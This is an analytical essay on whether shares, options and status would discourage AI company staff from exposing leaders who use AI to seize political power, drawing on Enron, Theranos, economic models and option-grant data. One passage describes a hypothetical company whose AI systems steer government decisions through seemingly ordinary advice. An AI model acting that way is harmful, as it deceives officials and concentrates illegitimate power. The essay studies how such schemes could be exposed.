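# How equity and status affect whether AI lab staff would expose a power grab

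## How a financial stake enters the decision to disclose

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing inside an organisation. Insiders often know things that regulators, journalists and even company boards cannot learn any other way. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. In at least 27 of the 30 cases, the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault. People usually picture a whistleblower as someone who has a salary and a reputation to lose, and who gained little from the wrongdoing beyond keeping their job.

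The leading AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which would be worth most if the company came to dominate its industry or gained power beyond it. If the company's leaders tried to use its AI systems to take control of a government, would an employee who stands to profit from the company's dominance expose them?

Disclosure means telling a regulator, a board, the press or the public about wrongdoing that an organisation's leaders want hidden. An employee's stake is whatever he or she stands to gain if the employer prospers, whether shares, options, future pay, status or position. Here, a power grab is an attempt by a company's leaders to use AI to gain illegitimate control over a state or society. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains that AI might make such attempts easier because people who once needed many supporters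 to seize power could rely on AI workforces instead. If a scheme needs fewer people, fewer can expose it, so each person's decision about whether to disclose matters more.

Co-optation means getting people who could object to go along by giving them a share in the outcome. It can be deliberate, as in a model by the economists Guido Friebel and Sergei Guriev in which managers use pay to keep subordinates quiet about inflated earnings. But equity can also co-opt people unintentionally. Equity granted years ago to recruit an engineer gives that engineer a share in whatever the company later becomes.

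### Options, restricted stock and the wait for a buyer

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so the holder gains only if the market price is higher. If the fixed price is $10 and the market price is $50, the holder gains $40 per share. If the market price then drops to $25, the share loses half its value, but the gain from the option shrinks to $15, a loss of more than 60%. Option holders therefore lose proportionally more than shareholders when the price falls. Options typically expire ten years after they are granted, with a separate deadline for people who leave the company, according to Morgan Stanley's *Equity Compensation*, a glossary for employees.

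Restricted stock is actual shares that an employee cannot sell, or would forfeit, until stated conditions are met. The usual condition is time, typically three to five years according to J. J. Keller's *Restricted stock*, and an employee who leaves sooner loses the shares. Vesting is the schedule by which granted equity becomes the employee's own, and options commonly vest the same way.

Shareholders in a listed company can sell on any trading day, subject to insider-trading rules, but staff at a private company often have to wait for a tender offer, an organised purchase of shares from holders. Between tender offers, an engineer may be worth millions on paper and have an ordinary bank balance. Financial advisers already worry about this for reasons unrelated to wrongdoing, and Fortune's *Employee stock options* (2025) cautions that employees with large grants can have too much of their wealth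 tied to one company. An employee in that position who exposes the company also damages their own main asset.

### What an employee weighs

Beri and Baker studied 30 cases of people who spoke out, and found a moral motive in at least 26, a grudge in at least ten and a financial motive in eight. The financial figure is low partly because few of these people had a chance to be paid. Only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have earned them a whistleblower award, which is usually a percentage of the money a government recovers.

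Employees who disclose also risk their jobs and retaliation from their employer. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67% of the cases, and speaking out harmed the whistleblower's career in 43 to 57%. (The ranges reflect cases on which Beri and Baker could find no clear evidence.) Legal protections for whistleblowers prohibit retaliation, but Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that many existing ones apply only to violations of the law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law, and the early moves in a power grab could also be legal. Even where retaliation is banned, employees can still lose money if the disclosure lowers the value of their shares.

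Legal liability can discourage disclosure or encourage it. An employee who took part in the wrongdoing may fear prosecution after speaking, but may fear it more if a colleague speaks first. Between 20 and 33% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were complicit in what they reported. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a formal model of reporting in Britain's National Health Service, includes a risk of this kind for colleagues who incriminate themselves by backing a whistleblower.

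Loyalty can also either encourage or discourage disclosure. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists among the influences on whistleblowing the seriousness of the allegation, confidence that the organisation would deal with it, and the employee's wish to put "their" organisation on the right track. An employee with that wish may well speak, but to a manager. Half of the people in Beri and Baker's sample first reported internally, but at least 83% eventually reported externally. Loyalty to colleagues, or fear of losing their regard, tends to discourage disclosure, and social pressure was a deterrent in at least 47% of the cases.

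The 30 cases reveal very little about how a financial stake affects the decision to disclose. Beri and Baker tabulate five deterrents, and the loss of the whistleblower's own shares is not one of them. Thirteen of the cases arose in government, where nobody holds equity. Beri and Baker also count it as a limitation that everyone in the sample spoke out. This matters more here than for most of their questions, because a stake large enough to keep someone silent would also keep that person off any list of whistleblowers. They find that conscience moves people who come forward, but a large holding could have outweighed conscience in any number of people who did not.

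### The stake cost of speaking

*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* sets the payoff from silence at zero. A whistleblower receives a benefit B if the report is upheld (with probability p) and a punishment P if it is not, and bears a personal cost c either way. Reporting is therefore better than silence when pB − (1 − p)P − c is greater than zero. Zero is a reasonable baseline for a nurse with no shares in the hospital, but it is too low for a shareholder, because silence itself has value to them.

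The stake cost of speaking, C, is the expected value of the stake if the employee stays silent, minus its value after disclosure:

C = (1 − q)H + qF − D

H is the value of the stake if the scheme holds. F is its value if the scheme collapses without the employee's help, and q is the chance of that happening. D is the value of the stake after disclosure. The terms (1 − q)H and qF add up to what silence is worth on average, and someone who speaks gives that up and keeps D. Reporting then pays only if pB − (1 − p)P − c is greater than C. (For this to work, P and c have to leave out anything already in the stake, such as future pay from the same employer, or the sum counts it twice.)

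Let H be 10, F be 1 and D be 2, in millions of dollars. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. An employee who puts the chance of collapse at 80% expects silence to be worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8, so C is 0.8. If the same employee puts the chance at 20%, silence is worth 8.2 and C rises to 6.2. At 95%, silence is worth 1.45, which is less than D, so C is −0.55 and even a holder with no conscience would gain by speaking early. C changes sign when q, the chance of collapse, is 8/9, or about 89%.

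The same holding can strongly deter an employee from disclosing or mildly encourage them to, depending on how long they expect the secret to last. That expectation is shaped by other people's choices, so an employee who thinks colleagues will talk has less reason to stay silent. If everyone at a company has a large stake and expects everyone else to keep quiet, the chance of exposure (q) is low and each of them stands to lose a lot by disclosing (C is high), which reinforces the silence.

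Comparing averages also leaves out risk. At q = 0.8, staying silent carries an 80% chance of ending up with $1 million and a 20% chance of $10 million. Many people would prefer a safe $2 million, even though silence is worth more on average. But the value of the stake after disclosure is seldom safe, and someone who expects a long legal fight may see speaking as the riskier choice.

The same formula applies to a power grab, but H becomes very hard to estimate. Shares in a company that had captured a government might be worth far more than any ordinary success could make them, provided the new rulers still honoured them.

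### Four kinds of stake

The figure for D depends on what exactly the employee holds. Suppose the $10 million consists of $4 million in vested shares and $6 million in unvested ones. If the scheme collapses unaided, every share keeps a tenth of its value, which gives F = 1. If the employee discloses early, before the damage has spread, the price only halves, but the company dismisses the employee, who forfeits everything unvested. What remains is half of the $4 million, so D = 2. Splitting C between the two holdings gives, in millions of dollars:

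| Chance of unaided collapse (q) | C on vested shares | C on unvested shares | Total C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 4.92 | 6.20 |
| 0.8 | −0.88 | 1.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | −1.42 | 0.87 | −0.55 |

At q = 0.8, someone with only the vested shares would be $880,000 better off speaking. Adding the unvested shares makes silence more profitable.

**Equity already sold** deters disclosure least. Three million dollars in the bank adds three to H, F and D, so it cancels out of C. Savings also make it easier to live without a salary. An employee who sold while knowing of a fraud is an exception, because they may have to return the money once the fraud comes to light.

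**Vested but unsold equity** normally survives a dismissal unless a contract says otherwise, so its holder worries about the price. In the example, these shares become a reason to speak once the chance of collapse passes about 56%, because early disclosure preserves more of their value than collapse does. The holder also has reasons to delay, such as an approaching tender offer at a private company or, sometimes, tax. Fortune explains that holders of American incentive stock options qualify for a lower tax rate only if they sell the shares more than two years after the grant and more than a year after buying them.

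Employees lose **unvested equity** if they leave, even quietly. Someone who dislikes what the leaders are doing can resign and keep vested shares, but unvested shares make that person more likely to stay and keep working for the scheme. If disclosure means certain dismissal, this part of C never falls below zero, since even a tenth of the shares is better than none. Unvested equity also encourages delay. Someone three months from a vesting date can decide to speak after it, but by then another vesting date is approaching.

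Status and future position don't vest and can't be sold. If the position is worth nothing after a collapse and nothing after disclosure, F and D are both zero and C is (1 − q)H. Putting a dollar figure on H is artificial, since it would have to cover influence over an important technology and the respect of colleagues as well as a title. Beri and Baker expect the social penalties for speaking out to be high in AI because the industry is relatively tight-knit. Speaking out can also raise a person's standing with other people, but this was a clear motive in only one case in their sample. The value of a future position also depends on whether whoever promised it can be trusted, so a promised place in an illegitimate government may not be worth much.

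### When the stake affects judgement

The discussion so far has assumed that an employee understands what the leaders are doing, judges it wrong and then weighs the personal loss from disclosing it. A financial stake may affect the employee's judgment before that last step. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If the theory is right, some employees will never weigh the loss, because they will never see anything to disclose.

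Two experiments give an idea of the size of the effect. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms five problems that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Nine of the auditors later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those told the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. The gap is modest, but it came from a single line in a hypothetical exercise, where the auditors had no real client and nobody to answer to.

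In the other experiment, which used real money, Moore and colleagues put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on. All of them had read the same file, but on average the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

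This fits older work on bargaining. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, traced self-serving judgements of fairness to people evaluating information selectively. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated one of the main experiments and got results largely in line with the original.

None of this shows that equity in particular distorts belief, and one result points the other way. Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, some a cut that depended on the sale price, and some the prospect of further business. These differences had no significant effect on the agents' private valuations, which suggests that taking a side was enough to bias them. With only 56 agents and a few dollars at issue, the test was too small to rule out an effect from several million dollars. But if the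 result holds, an employee who sold every share would still tend to see matters as the company does. Moore and colleagues suggest that money may be such an obvious external motive that people can attribute their partisan behaviour to it without changing their beliefs. It is hard to say whether shares feel external in that way to someone who has spent years helping to make them valuable.

According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, material incentives influence people more when they lack an internal motive, for instance because the misconduct seems minor. If an employee's position biases them to see a scheme as less serious than it is, they would therefore feel less moral obligation to disclose it, and the financial stake they could lose by speaking would influence them more.

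A power grab could leave a lot of room for that. 80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented company whose AI systems shift one government decision after another, without its executives ever staging a coup. The systems do this through risk assessments and recommendations that could each pass for ordinary advice. An employee who asked whether any single step was wrong would be in much the same position as the auditors, because no rule would settle the question and the employer would prefer one of the answers.

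## Theranos and Enron: what staff stood to gain from the fraud

If people who expose frauds gained little from them beyond keeping their jobs, their willingness to speak is poor evidence of whether an engineer with several million dollars in shares would do the same. Theranos and Enron allow a rough check on how much such people had gained. Theranos was private, so its staff had no open market for their equity, while Enron's shares traded on the stock exchange and its executives sold millions of them.

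### Theranos and Volkswagen

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Investors valued it at about $9 billion in 2014, although its device was unreliable. Three people from its laboratory helped expose the company. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, resigned in late 2014 and became an important source for John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter. Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather sat on the Theranos board, complained to regulators in New York State and later talked to Carreyrou. Erika Cheung, who had joined the laboratory straight from university, wrote to the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories.

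Start-ups often grant options even to junior staff, but many require a year of employment before any vest. Cheung and Shultz each left after less than a year in a full-time job, so on those terms neither would have had any vested options, whatever a grant seemed to be worth at Theranos's $9 billion valuation. Rosendorff stayed about a year and a half, long enough for part of any grant to vest. This reasoning relies on common practice and doesn't establish what the three earned or what their contracts gave them. Cheung and Rosendorff also spoke to outsiders only after resigning, when they had already given up their salaries and any unvested options.

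The Theranos whistleblowers mostly risked legal trouble. The company's lawyers pursued former employees over their confidentiality agreements, and Shultz's family spent more than $400,000 on his defence. Colleagues who stayed could cash in any equity they held only if the deception lasted until the company went public, was sold or arranged for staff to sell their shares. Theranos dissolved in 2018 and its shares became worthless.

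Volkswagen's engineers had even less of a direct stake. They wrote software that detected official emissions tests and reduced a diesel car's pollution only during them. Volkswagen paid its German workers a yearly bonus linked to profits, but one engineer's share of any profit from the deception must have been small. In 2017, an American judge sentenced one of the engineers, James Liang, to 40 months in prison. His lawyer blamed misguided loyalty to the company. A defence lawyer has good reason to play down greed, but loyalty and job security are plausible motives for a salaried employee.

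### Who held Enron's shares

Enron, an energy-trading company, was the seventh-largest company in the United States before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Part of its fraud worked through entities called Raptors, which had supposedly taken on the risk that some of Enron's investments would lose value. By August 2001 the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million and had little to pay with except Enron's own falling shares. Enron's shareholders would therefore bear losses that its accounts left out. *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2002) records the February 2002 sworn testimony of Sherron Watkins, a vice-president who had noticed this while reviewing assets for sale.

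Enron shares were not confined to the executive floor. Watkins held some in her 401(k), an American retirement account, and had options as well. Peter Deutsch, a congressman on the committee, spoke of employees who had put their entire life savings into Enron stock through these accounts. As the price fell that autumn, the company told employees that they couldn't move assets out of Enron stock, according to Time's *What Did They Know And...When Did They Know It?*

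Top executives did far better, allegedly cashing in options worth between $35 million and $250 million each. *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2005) takes that range from a book about the company. Prosecutors later questioned Kenneth Lay, the chairman, about $70 million of stock he had sold in 2001, according to International Business Times' *Enron's Lay Hid Business Data, Stock Sales*. Lay said he had sold the shares back to Enron to pay down debt. Jeffrey Skilling, who resigned as chief executive that August, sold 500,000 shares for $15.5 million on 17 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Testimony Turns to Skilling's Stock Trades*. He sold tens of millions of dollars' worth in total in the 15 months before the bankruptcy. He attributed the earlier sales to tax bills and a home construction loan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Skilling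 Is Pressed on Stock Sales*.

Managers below these two also gained. Deutsch gave the committee a list of share sales by Enron's management totaling 17 million shares and $1.1 billion. He thought the sellers must have known what was coming. Watkins was less sure, because she thought many of them believed the accounting was somehow legitimate.

Some staff also profited without selling shares. Another congressman, Bart Stupak, described employees who had put about $5,800 into one of the side partnerships and received a million dollars within two or three months. Watkins told him that nobody had ever offered her such a chance. In the week before the bankruptcy, Enron paid retention bonuses, some above $1 million, to people who agreed to stay for 90 days. By her account, the 4,000 people it dismissed got cheques for $4,000.

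### Watkins's memo and her own shares

Watkins wrote to Lay anonymously in mid-August 2001, then met him on 22 August and gave him a set of memos. In a passage reprinted by Time, she asked whether "those of us who didn't get rich over the last few years" could afford to stay. Friebel and Guriev treat this as a sign that the few attempts to blow the whistle at Enron came from people who had missed out on the option gains. The line fits that reading, but in the same memo Watkins also feared that her eight years at Enron would be worth nothing on her résumé once the scandal broke. She therefore had something to lose from a collapse even without a fortune in shares, and warning Lay was a way to try to prevent it.

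Watkins's warning reached only the company, its lawyers and a friend of hers at its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Congressional investigators found her memo among thousands of documents, according to PBS NewsHour's *Enron Memo Warned of Financial Troubles* (2002), and it became public in January 2002, after the bankruptcy. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales credit the press, rather than Watkins, with exposing Enron. The chairman of the hearing said she was not a whistleblower in the conventional sense.

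Her own holdings were small. She told the committee that she regularly diversified and never held much Enron stock. She sold $31,000 worth in late August 2001, shortly after meeting Lay, and made about $17,000 from options in early October. Almost none of her options had been worth exercising when the share price fell to the low 20s in September. The price then recovered to the mid-30s and two blocks of options had value again, so she sold in what she described as a panic after the September 11 attacks. At the trial of Lay and Skilling in 2006, she admitted that selling had not been proper because she knew more than the market did, Fox News reported. Even so, Lay's $70 million was more than 1,400 times what she took out.

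In October 2001 Watkins put the chance that the affair would pass quietly at less than 5%. In the terms of the stake cost of speaking, q, the chance that the scheme collapses unaided, was above 95%. In the earlier example a chance that high gave a shareholder a financial reason to speak early, because early disclosure saved part of the value of the shares. Watkins expected no such saving. She thought that going to the press or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, would bring the company down at once. If disclosure is as destructive as collapse, D equals F and the formula reduces to:

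C = (1 − q)(H − F)

This amount is never negative as long as the stake is worth more if the scheme holds. At q = 0.95, it is a twentieth of the difference between H and F. For a holding like hers, that is a few thousand dollars at most, so her shares can't have kept her from going outside the company.

She gave other reasons. She feared that Enron's 20,000 employees would blame her for destroying their livelihoods, and she hoped that Lay could correct the accounts and shore up the company's finances before the news broke. She thought she would lose her job if she raised the matter with Skilling or with Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who ran the partnerships. Fastow did want her fired when he learned of the memos, and Enron sought advice on the consequences of dismissing her within two days of her meeting with Lay, but she kept her job until November 2002. By 2006 she was earning $20,000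 to $30,000 a speech, though she told the court that experts considered her unemployable. Two speeches brought in about as much as all the Enron stock she sold in the autumn of 2001, but she could hardly have counted on such fees then.

Watkins linked the silence of better-paid colleagues to money. Asked about the culture, she said most people didn't want to rock the boat because Enron paid very well and its stock had been performing very well. This is the most direct testimony from Enron that a financial stake discouraged dissent, but it is one employee's impression of other people's motives.

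Watkins's testimony also supports other explanations for the silence. Many people in the finance group and in the units that used the Raptors knew about them, and many assumed that some accounting rule allowed the arrangement, since Arthur Andersen and Enron's law firm had approved it. When Ray Bowen, an executive, complained, Fastow loudly reprimanded him, and the subject became off limits. Rick Buy, the chief risk officer, told Watkins he would rather not see her memos. One manager told her, "I wish we would get caught", though that manager could have reported the fraud. Pay, fear and trust in the auditors all discouraged staff from speaking up, and the testimony doesn't show how much each mattered.

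### How a chief executive could buy silence

Friebel and Guriev isolate the effect of money with a formal model of a chief executive and two division managers. Each division produces either 1 or 0, and a manager who works harder has a better chance of producing 1. The chief executive sees both results, but each manager sees only their own. The chief executive then reports a total to outside investors, who believe it, and can sell some shares at the resulting price before the truth comes out. Overstating the total by 1 later costs the company a modest amount, and overstating it by 2 is too expensive to consider. When the chief executive holds enough shares that can be sold early, the outcomes are as follows.

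| Division A | Division B | True total | Reported total | Who can prove the report false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Nobody |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Manager B |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Manager A |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Nobody, because it is true |

Only managers whose divisions failed can have evidence of the fraud. A reported total of 2 is true only if both divisions produced 1, so a manager whose division produced nothing knows the report is false and can prove it by revealing that division's result. A manager whose division succeeded can't tell, because the other division might also have produced 1. If both divisions fail and the report is 1, neither manager knows it is false, because the other division might have produced the 1.

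That manager can now ask for money. Let s be the fraction of the company that the chief executive can sell early, and l the fraction that he or she must keep until the truth is out. Silence raises the value of the early shares by s, since the reported total is higher by 1. The company pays the bribe b, so the chief executive bears only the fraction s + l of it and the other shareholders bear the rest. The two insiders together therefore gain s + (1 − s − l)b from silence. If the manager can bargain for a fraction γ of this joint gain, then:

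b = γs / (1 − γ(1 − s − l))

In one of Friebel and Guriev's examples, the chief executive can sell 7.8% of the company early, keeps nothing for later, and splits the gain equally with the manager. The inflated price is worth 0.078 to the chief executive, yet the manager's bribe is about 0.072. Such a large bribe makes sense because the company pays it. The chief executive bears only 7.8% of the cost and so also ends up about 0.072 better off.

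This arrangement hurts other people, because a manager who can earn money by failing has less reason to work, and a chief executive who plans to overstate results anyway has less reason to reward success. In the same example, each division's chance of success falls from 50% to 31%, and the share price rises from 0.5 to 1.29 while the company's true value drops to 0.08. The original shareholders may still prefer this arrangement if they plan to sell enough of their shares before the truth comes out.

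The chief executive can also avoid the bargaining by paying in advance. Each manager's contract could reduce the bonus for a successful division by b and add a payment of b if the early share price reflects a total of 2. Every manager would then receive the same amount as with the bribe. The manager with proof would already get b for saying nothing, and exposing the report would lower the price and cancel the payment. In the stake cost of speaking, q is zero because nobody else can reveal the truth before the shares are sold, D is zero because disclosure cancels the payment, and C equals b.

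This is deliberate co-optation, and it depends on when the manager is paid. An early payment rewards the manager for protecting a false price. Stock held until the truth emerged would not, because its value would depend on the company's real output. Friebel and Guriev suggest that such early payments may explain why companies gave options to middle- and lower-level staff during booms. They also report two rival explanations from other economists: options help to retain staff, and boards wrongly thought options were cheap. The model contains no data to test which explanation is right, though one can check whether companies that misreport grant more options to ordinary employees. The argument about equity comes from a 2005 draft. The abstract of the published article, *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev 2012), describes only the bribe and the effort it discourages.

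They mention two other ways to keep managers quiet. One is to promote them. Something a little like this happened at Enron, where the treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, gave Skilling an ultimatum about Fastow's conflicts of interest and soon received an offer to join a new venture. McMahon told Watkins he thought Skilling was setting him up for a fall, so the offer may have been a punishment. The other way is to tolerate managers' own misconduct, so that they can't report the chief executive without exposing it.

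### What the model leaves out

Managers in the model care only about money and effort, and have no conscience or fear of prison or of what colleagues will think. A manager with evidence also knows for certain that the report is false. At Enron, many people knew about the Raptors but assumed the accounting was allowed, so they would have had no threat to make. Watkins does not fit the model's whistleblower either. She had no failing division of her own, and discovered the problem because her job required her to collect figures from several units.

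Friebel and Guriev also consider what happens when someone can see more than one unit. If four divisions report directly to the chief executive, the chief executive can safely report a total of 3 even if every division has failed, because no manager can rule out that the other three succeeded. If two supervisors each oversee two of these failed divisions, both know that any total above 2 is false. The chief executive also keeps less of the gain when more managers hold proof. If two managers bargain separately, an equal split with each leaves the chief executive with a third of the gain instead of half. A company can therefore pay less for silence by keeping its staff ignorant of one another's work. The basic model assumes that managers cannot compare notes, which is a strong assumption about colleagues who may talk regularly.

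Bargaining always succeeds in the basic model, so nobody blows the whistle, but real negotiations can fail. Friebel and Guriev cite Whitley, a Coca-Cola executive who was laid off and asked for $44.4 million, claiming the company had retaliated against him for raising concerns about accounting fraud. Coca-Cola refused, the dispute became public, and he eventually settled for $100,000 plus $140,000 in severance and $300,000 for his lawyers. Stronger legal protection would help managers even if they never used it, because they could charge more for their silence. Fraud would then pay less and should become rarer, although each remaining fraud would do more damage inside the company.

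Friebel and Guriev assume that investors believe every report, but this assumption matters less than it seems. In a version they sketch with sceptical investors, who discount good results but can't tell honest companies from dishonest ones, the chief executive still has reason to overstate results and to pay for silence.

### Who shared in the gains

The premise fits the people who came forward reasonably well. Watkins made less than $50,000 from her late sales, and Cheung and Shultz probably left Theranos with no vested equity. It also fits Volkswagen's engineers, if we count only their direct gains. But these cases, like Beri and Baker's sample, leave out employees who stayed silent and grew rich.

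Enron's executives and other managers sold more than a billion dollars of stock, and a few employees made large sums from the partnerships. The SEC alleged in its complaint against Lay, Skilling and the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, that all three had acted for personal gain. At least some of the managers who knew about the Raptors had evidence of the fraud and stood to lose a lot if anyone used it.

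Ordinary Enron employees with company stock in their retirement accounts gained on paper while the fraud inflated the price, though most of those who held on lost nearly everything. Despite those losses, they had a financial reason to stay silent, because people decide whether to speak before they know how things will end. But most ordinary employees had nothing to disclose. According to Watkins, whole sections of the company, including the pipeline and trading groups, had no idea what the Raptors were.

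Enron's insiders could also sell their shares before the collapse. The chief executive in the model relies on being able to do this, but Theranos's staff could not. Employees of a private company therefore stand to lose the most money by speaking up in the months before a share sale.

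## Option grants and whistleblowing at 663 companies accused of misreporting

In Friebel and Guriev's model, a chief executive who overstates profits may pay staff to keep quiet. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for signs of such payments at American companies accused of misreporting, which means publishing financial results that overstate how well a company is doing. While misreporting, these companies granted more stock options to rank-and-file employees, the people below the senior executives. The companies that granted more options were less likely to have a whistleblower.

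### The companies and the measure

Shareholders who lose money when a share price collapses can sue the company together in a class action, claiming that it misled them. Call and colleagues searched a Stanford University database of these lawsuits and found 784 cases against 663 companies for the years 1996 to 2011. According to Columbia Business School, where co-author Rajgopal teaches, the cases spanned 1,243 violation years, or about a year and a half per case. The comparison group was every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had no alleged violation. This group includes companies of very different ages, sizes and industries, so its average can differ from that of the accused companies for reasons unrelated to misreporting.

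Companies publish what their top executives receive but not what each ordinary employee gets, so researchers have to infer employees' grants from company-wide totals. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) modelled their option measure on Call and colleagues'. In *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, they explain that researchers can infer option grants this way but not restricted stock, because the standard databases give no company-wide total for it. Call and colleagues' results therefore cover only options, which they measure as a percentage of all the company's shares. If a company has 100 million shares and grants its staff options on 2 million, the figure is 2%.

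A company-wide percentage doesn't show who got the options. It can be the same whether a company gives small grants to five hundred clerks or large ones to ten finance managers, who are much more likely to know that the accounts are false.

Posner, writing on Cooley PubCo, a blog about the law of public companies, sets out the averages:

| Companies and period | Options as a share of stock outstanding |
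|---|---|
| Accused companies, grants before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, grants during it | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, grants after discovery | 1.67% |
| Control companies, grants | 1.62% |
| Accused companies with a whistleblower, grants during it | 1.37% |
| Accused companies without one, grants during it | 2.44% |
| Accused companies with a whistleblower, total holdings | 3.47% |
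| Accused companies without one, total holdings | 6.14% |

A weighted average of 1.37% and 2.44% can't be as high as 2.49%, so the comparisons between companies with and without a whistleblower must use a somewhat different sample from the other comparisons.

### Grants before, during and after the misreporting

While they were allegedly misreporting, the accused companies granted options at a rate of 2.49%, about 54% more than the control companies' 1.62%. But they had already been granting 2.17% beforehand, so most of the gap (0.55 of 0.87 percentage points) existed before the alleged misreporting. Executives can't have made those earlier grants to hide the misreporting unless it started before the dates claimed in the lawsuits.

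The rise from 2.17% to 2.49%, about 15%, is better evidence because it compares the accused companies with themselves. Lasting features such as a company's industry can't explain a change over time. Other things do change, though. A company that reports excellent results may hire quickly, and new recruits often get options. (Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, gives 14% as the gap between accused and unaccused companies, but the figure fits this rise instead.)

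After discovery, grants fell by a third, to almost the level of the control companies. Executives who no longer had a secret to protect would have had less reason to grant options generously. Scandals and lawsuits may also have reduced grants by leading companies to stop hiring or replace their management. Some of the drop could simply reflect timing, since the years after discovery are later ones, and American companies cut their option grants after the stock market fell in 2000, whether or not they had been accused of misreporting.

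The percentages also don't account for changes in the share price. If misreporting inflated the price, options on 2.49% of the shares covered more dollars' worth of stock than they would have without the misreporting. The amount employees stood to gain therefore probably rose by more than 15%.

### Companies with and without a whistleblower

These changes in grants are evidence about what executives did. To find out whether employees then stayed silent, Call and colleagues compared accused companies where an employee had gone to a regulator or the press with those where none had. The companies without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options during the misreporting, a statistically significant difference, and their employees held 77% more options in total.

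The figures for total holdings are closer to what an employee stands to lose by speaking, because disclosure puts everything they hold at risk, including options from earlier years. Some of those options must date from before the misreporting, when executives had no reason to buy anyone's silence. If these older options also kept employees quiet, executives co-opted them unintentionally.

But holdings can also fall because employees who already suspect a fraud expect the share price to collapse, so they exercise their options and sell. *Inside the Firm* (Karimi, 2025) cites research by Babenko and Sen showing that employees' purchases of their own company's stock predict its returns over the following year, so ordinary employees seem to know something the market doesn't. Widespread suspicion of fraud at a company could therefore both lower holdings and make a whistleblower more likely, without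 either causing the other.

Company size also complicates the comparison. Suppose everyone who knows about a fraud has a 1% chance of reporting it, whatever they own. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 10% if ten people know and about 39% if fifty know. Large companies probably have more people who know, and they tend to grant a smaller percentage of their shares each year. A comparison of averages could therefore show fewer options at companies with whistleblowers even if options had no effect on anyone's decision to report.

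The number of whistleblowers was also small. According to Morris, they targeted only about 10% of the companies, or roughly 66 of the 663, so a few unusual companies could shift the average. A lawsuit doesn't prove fraud, either. Volatile technology companies granted many options, and a sudden fall in the share price can lead to a class action even if nobody lied. An innocent company has no whistleblower because it has nothing to expose, but these data don't distinguish it from a company whose staff kept quiet about fraud.

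Call and colleagues may have underestimated how much options keep employees silent, because they could study only companies that someone had accused. If options kept every employee at a company silent and nobody else discovered the fraud, that company would not be in their data.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is "circumstantial", because they can't observe why employees did or didn't speak and so can't rule out other explanations. Rajgopal sounded surer in the university's publicity. In Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), he said that giving employees slightly more in stock incentives can make them less likely to report misconduct they see. The same article mentions that companies with an arrogant culture were more likely both to misreport and to use stock-based pay. This makes his claim harder to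 support, because such a culture could also frighten people out of speaking, which would explain both the options and the silence without one causing the other.

### Sloan's criticism

In a reply the journal printed alongside the paper, the accounting researcher Richard Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and asked for further research to rule out alternative explanations. Holderness and colleagues describe two of his alternatives.

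One possible explanation is a shortage of cash. A company running out of money may inflate its results to keep investors interested, and may pay staff in options because granting them uses no cash. *Stock Option Plans for Non-Executive Employees*, which examined 756 companies between 1994 and 1997, found that companies relied more on options when they had trouble raising finance. A cash shortage would explain why the accused companies were granting so many options even before they misreported.

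Sloan's other explanation is that the shares were overvalued. Suppose a share is worth $30, but false accounts have pushed the price to $50. The company can grant options to buy shares at $50, and employees who believe the accounts will accept the options as part of their pay. If the price later drops to $30, the options are worthless and have cost the company nothing. This would explain why grants rose during the misreporting and fell afterwards.

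Both explanations are about why companies granted options, so they challenge the idea that executives set out to buy silence, but they don't rule out that the options kept employees quiet. An option granted to save cash gives its holder the same reason to protect the share price as one granted as a bribe. In the example, if the deception continues and the price reaches $70, the employee gains $20 per option. If the truth comes out, whoever reveals it, the employee gains nothing, so the stake cost of speaking is (1 − q)H.

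Sloan's explanations are less convincing for the comparison between companies with and without a whistleblower. A cash shortage doesn't obviously make employees less likely to speak up, although companies short of cash may be young and small, with fewer people who could. That comparison is also more relevant to AI companies, which have ordinary reasons to pay staff in equity, because a large holding could discourage disclosure whether or not anyone intended it to.

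### The reply from Holderness and colleagues

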